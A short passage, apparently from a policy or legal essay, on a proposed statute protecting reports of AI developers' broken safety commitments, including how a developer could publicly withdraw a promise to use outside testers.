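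Companies may also promise less if broken promises lead to protected reports. The proposed statute limits this effect by imposing no penalty for the breach and letting a company publicly withdraw a commitment. If a developer announced before the launch that it would no longer use outside testers, the engineer would have nothing to report under that statute, but the developer's customers, its rivals and the government would know that the testing had stopped.
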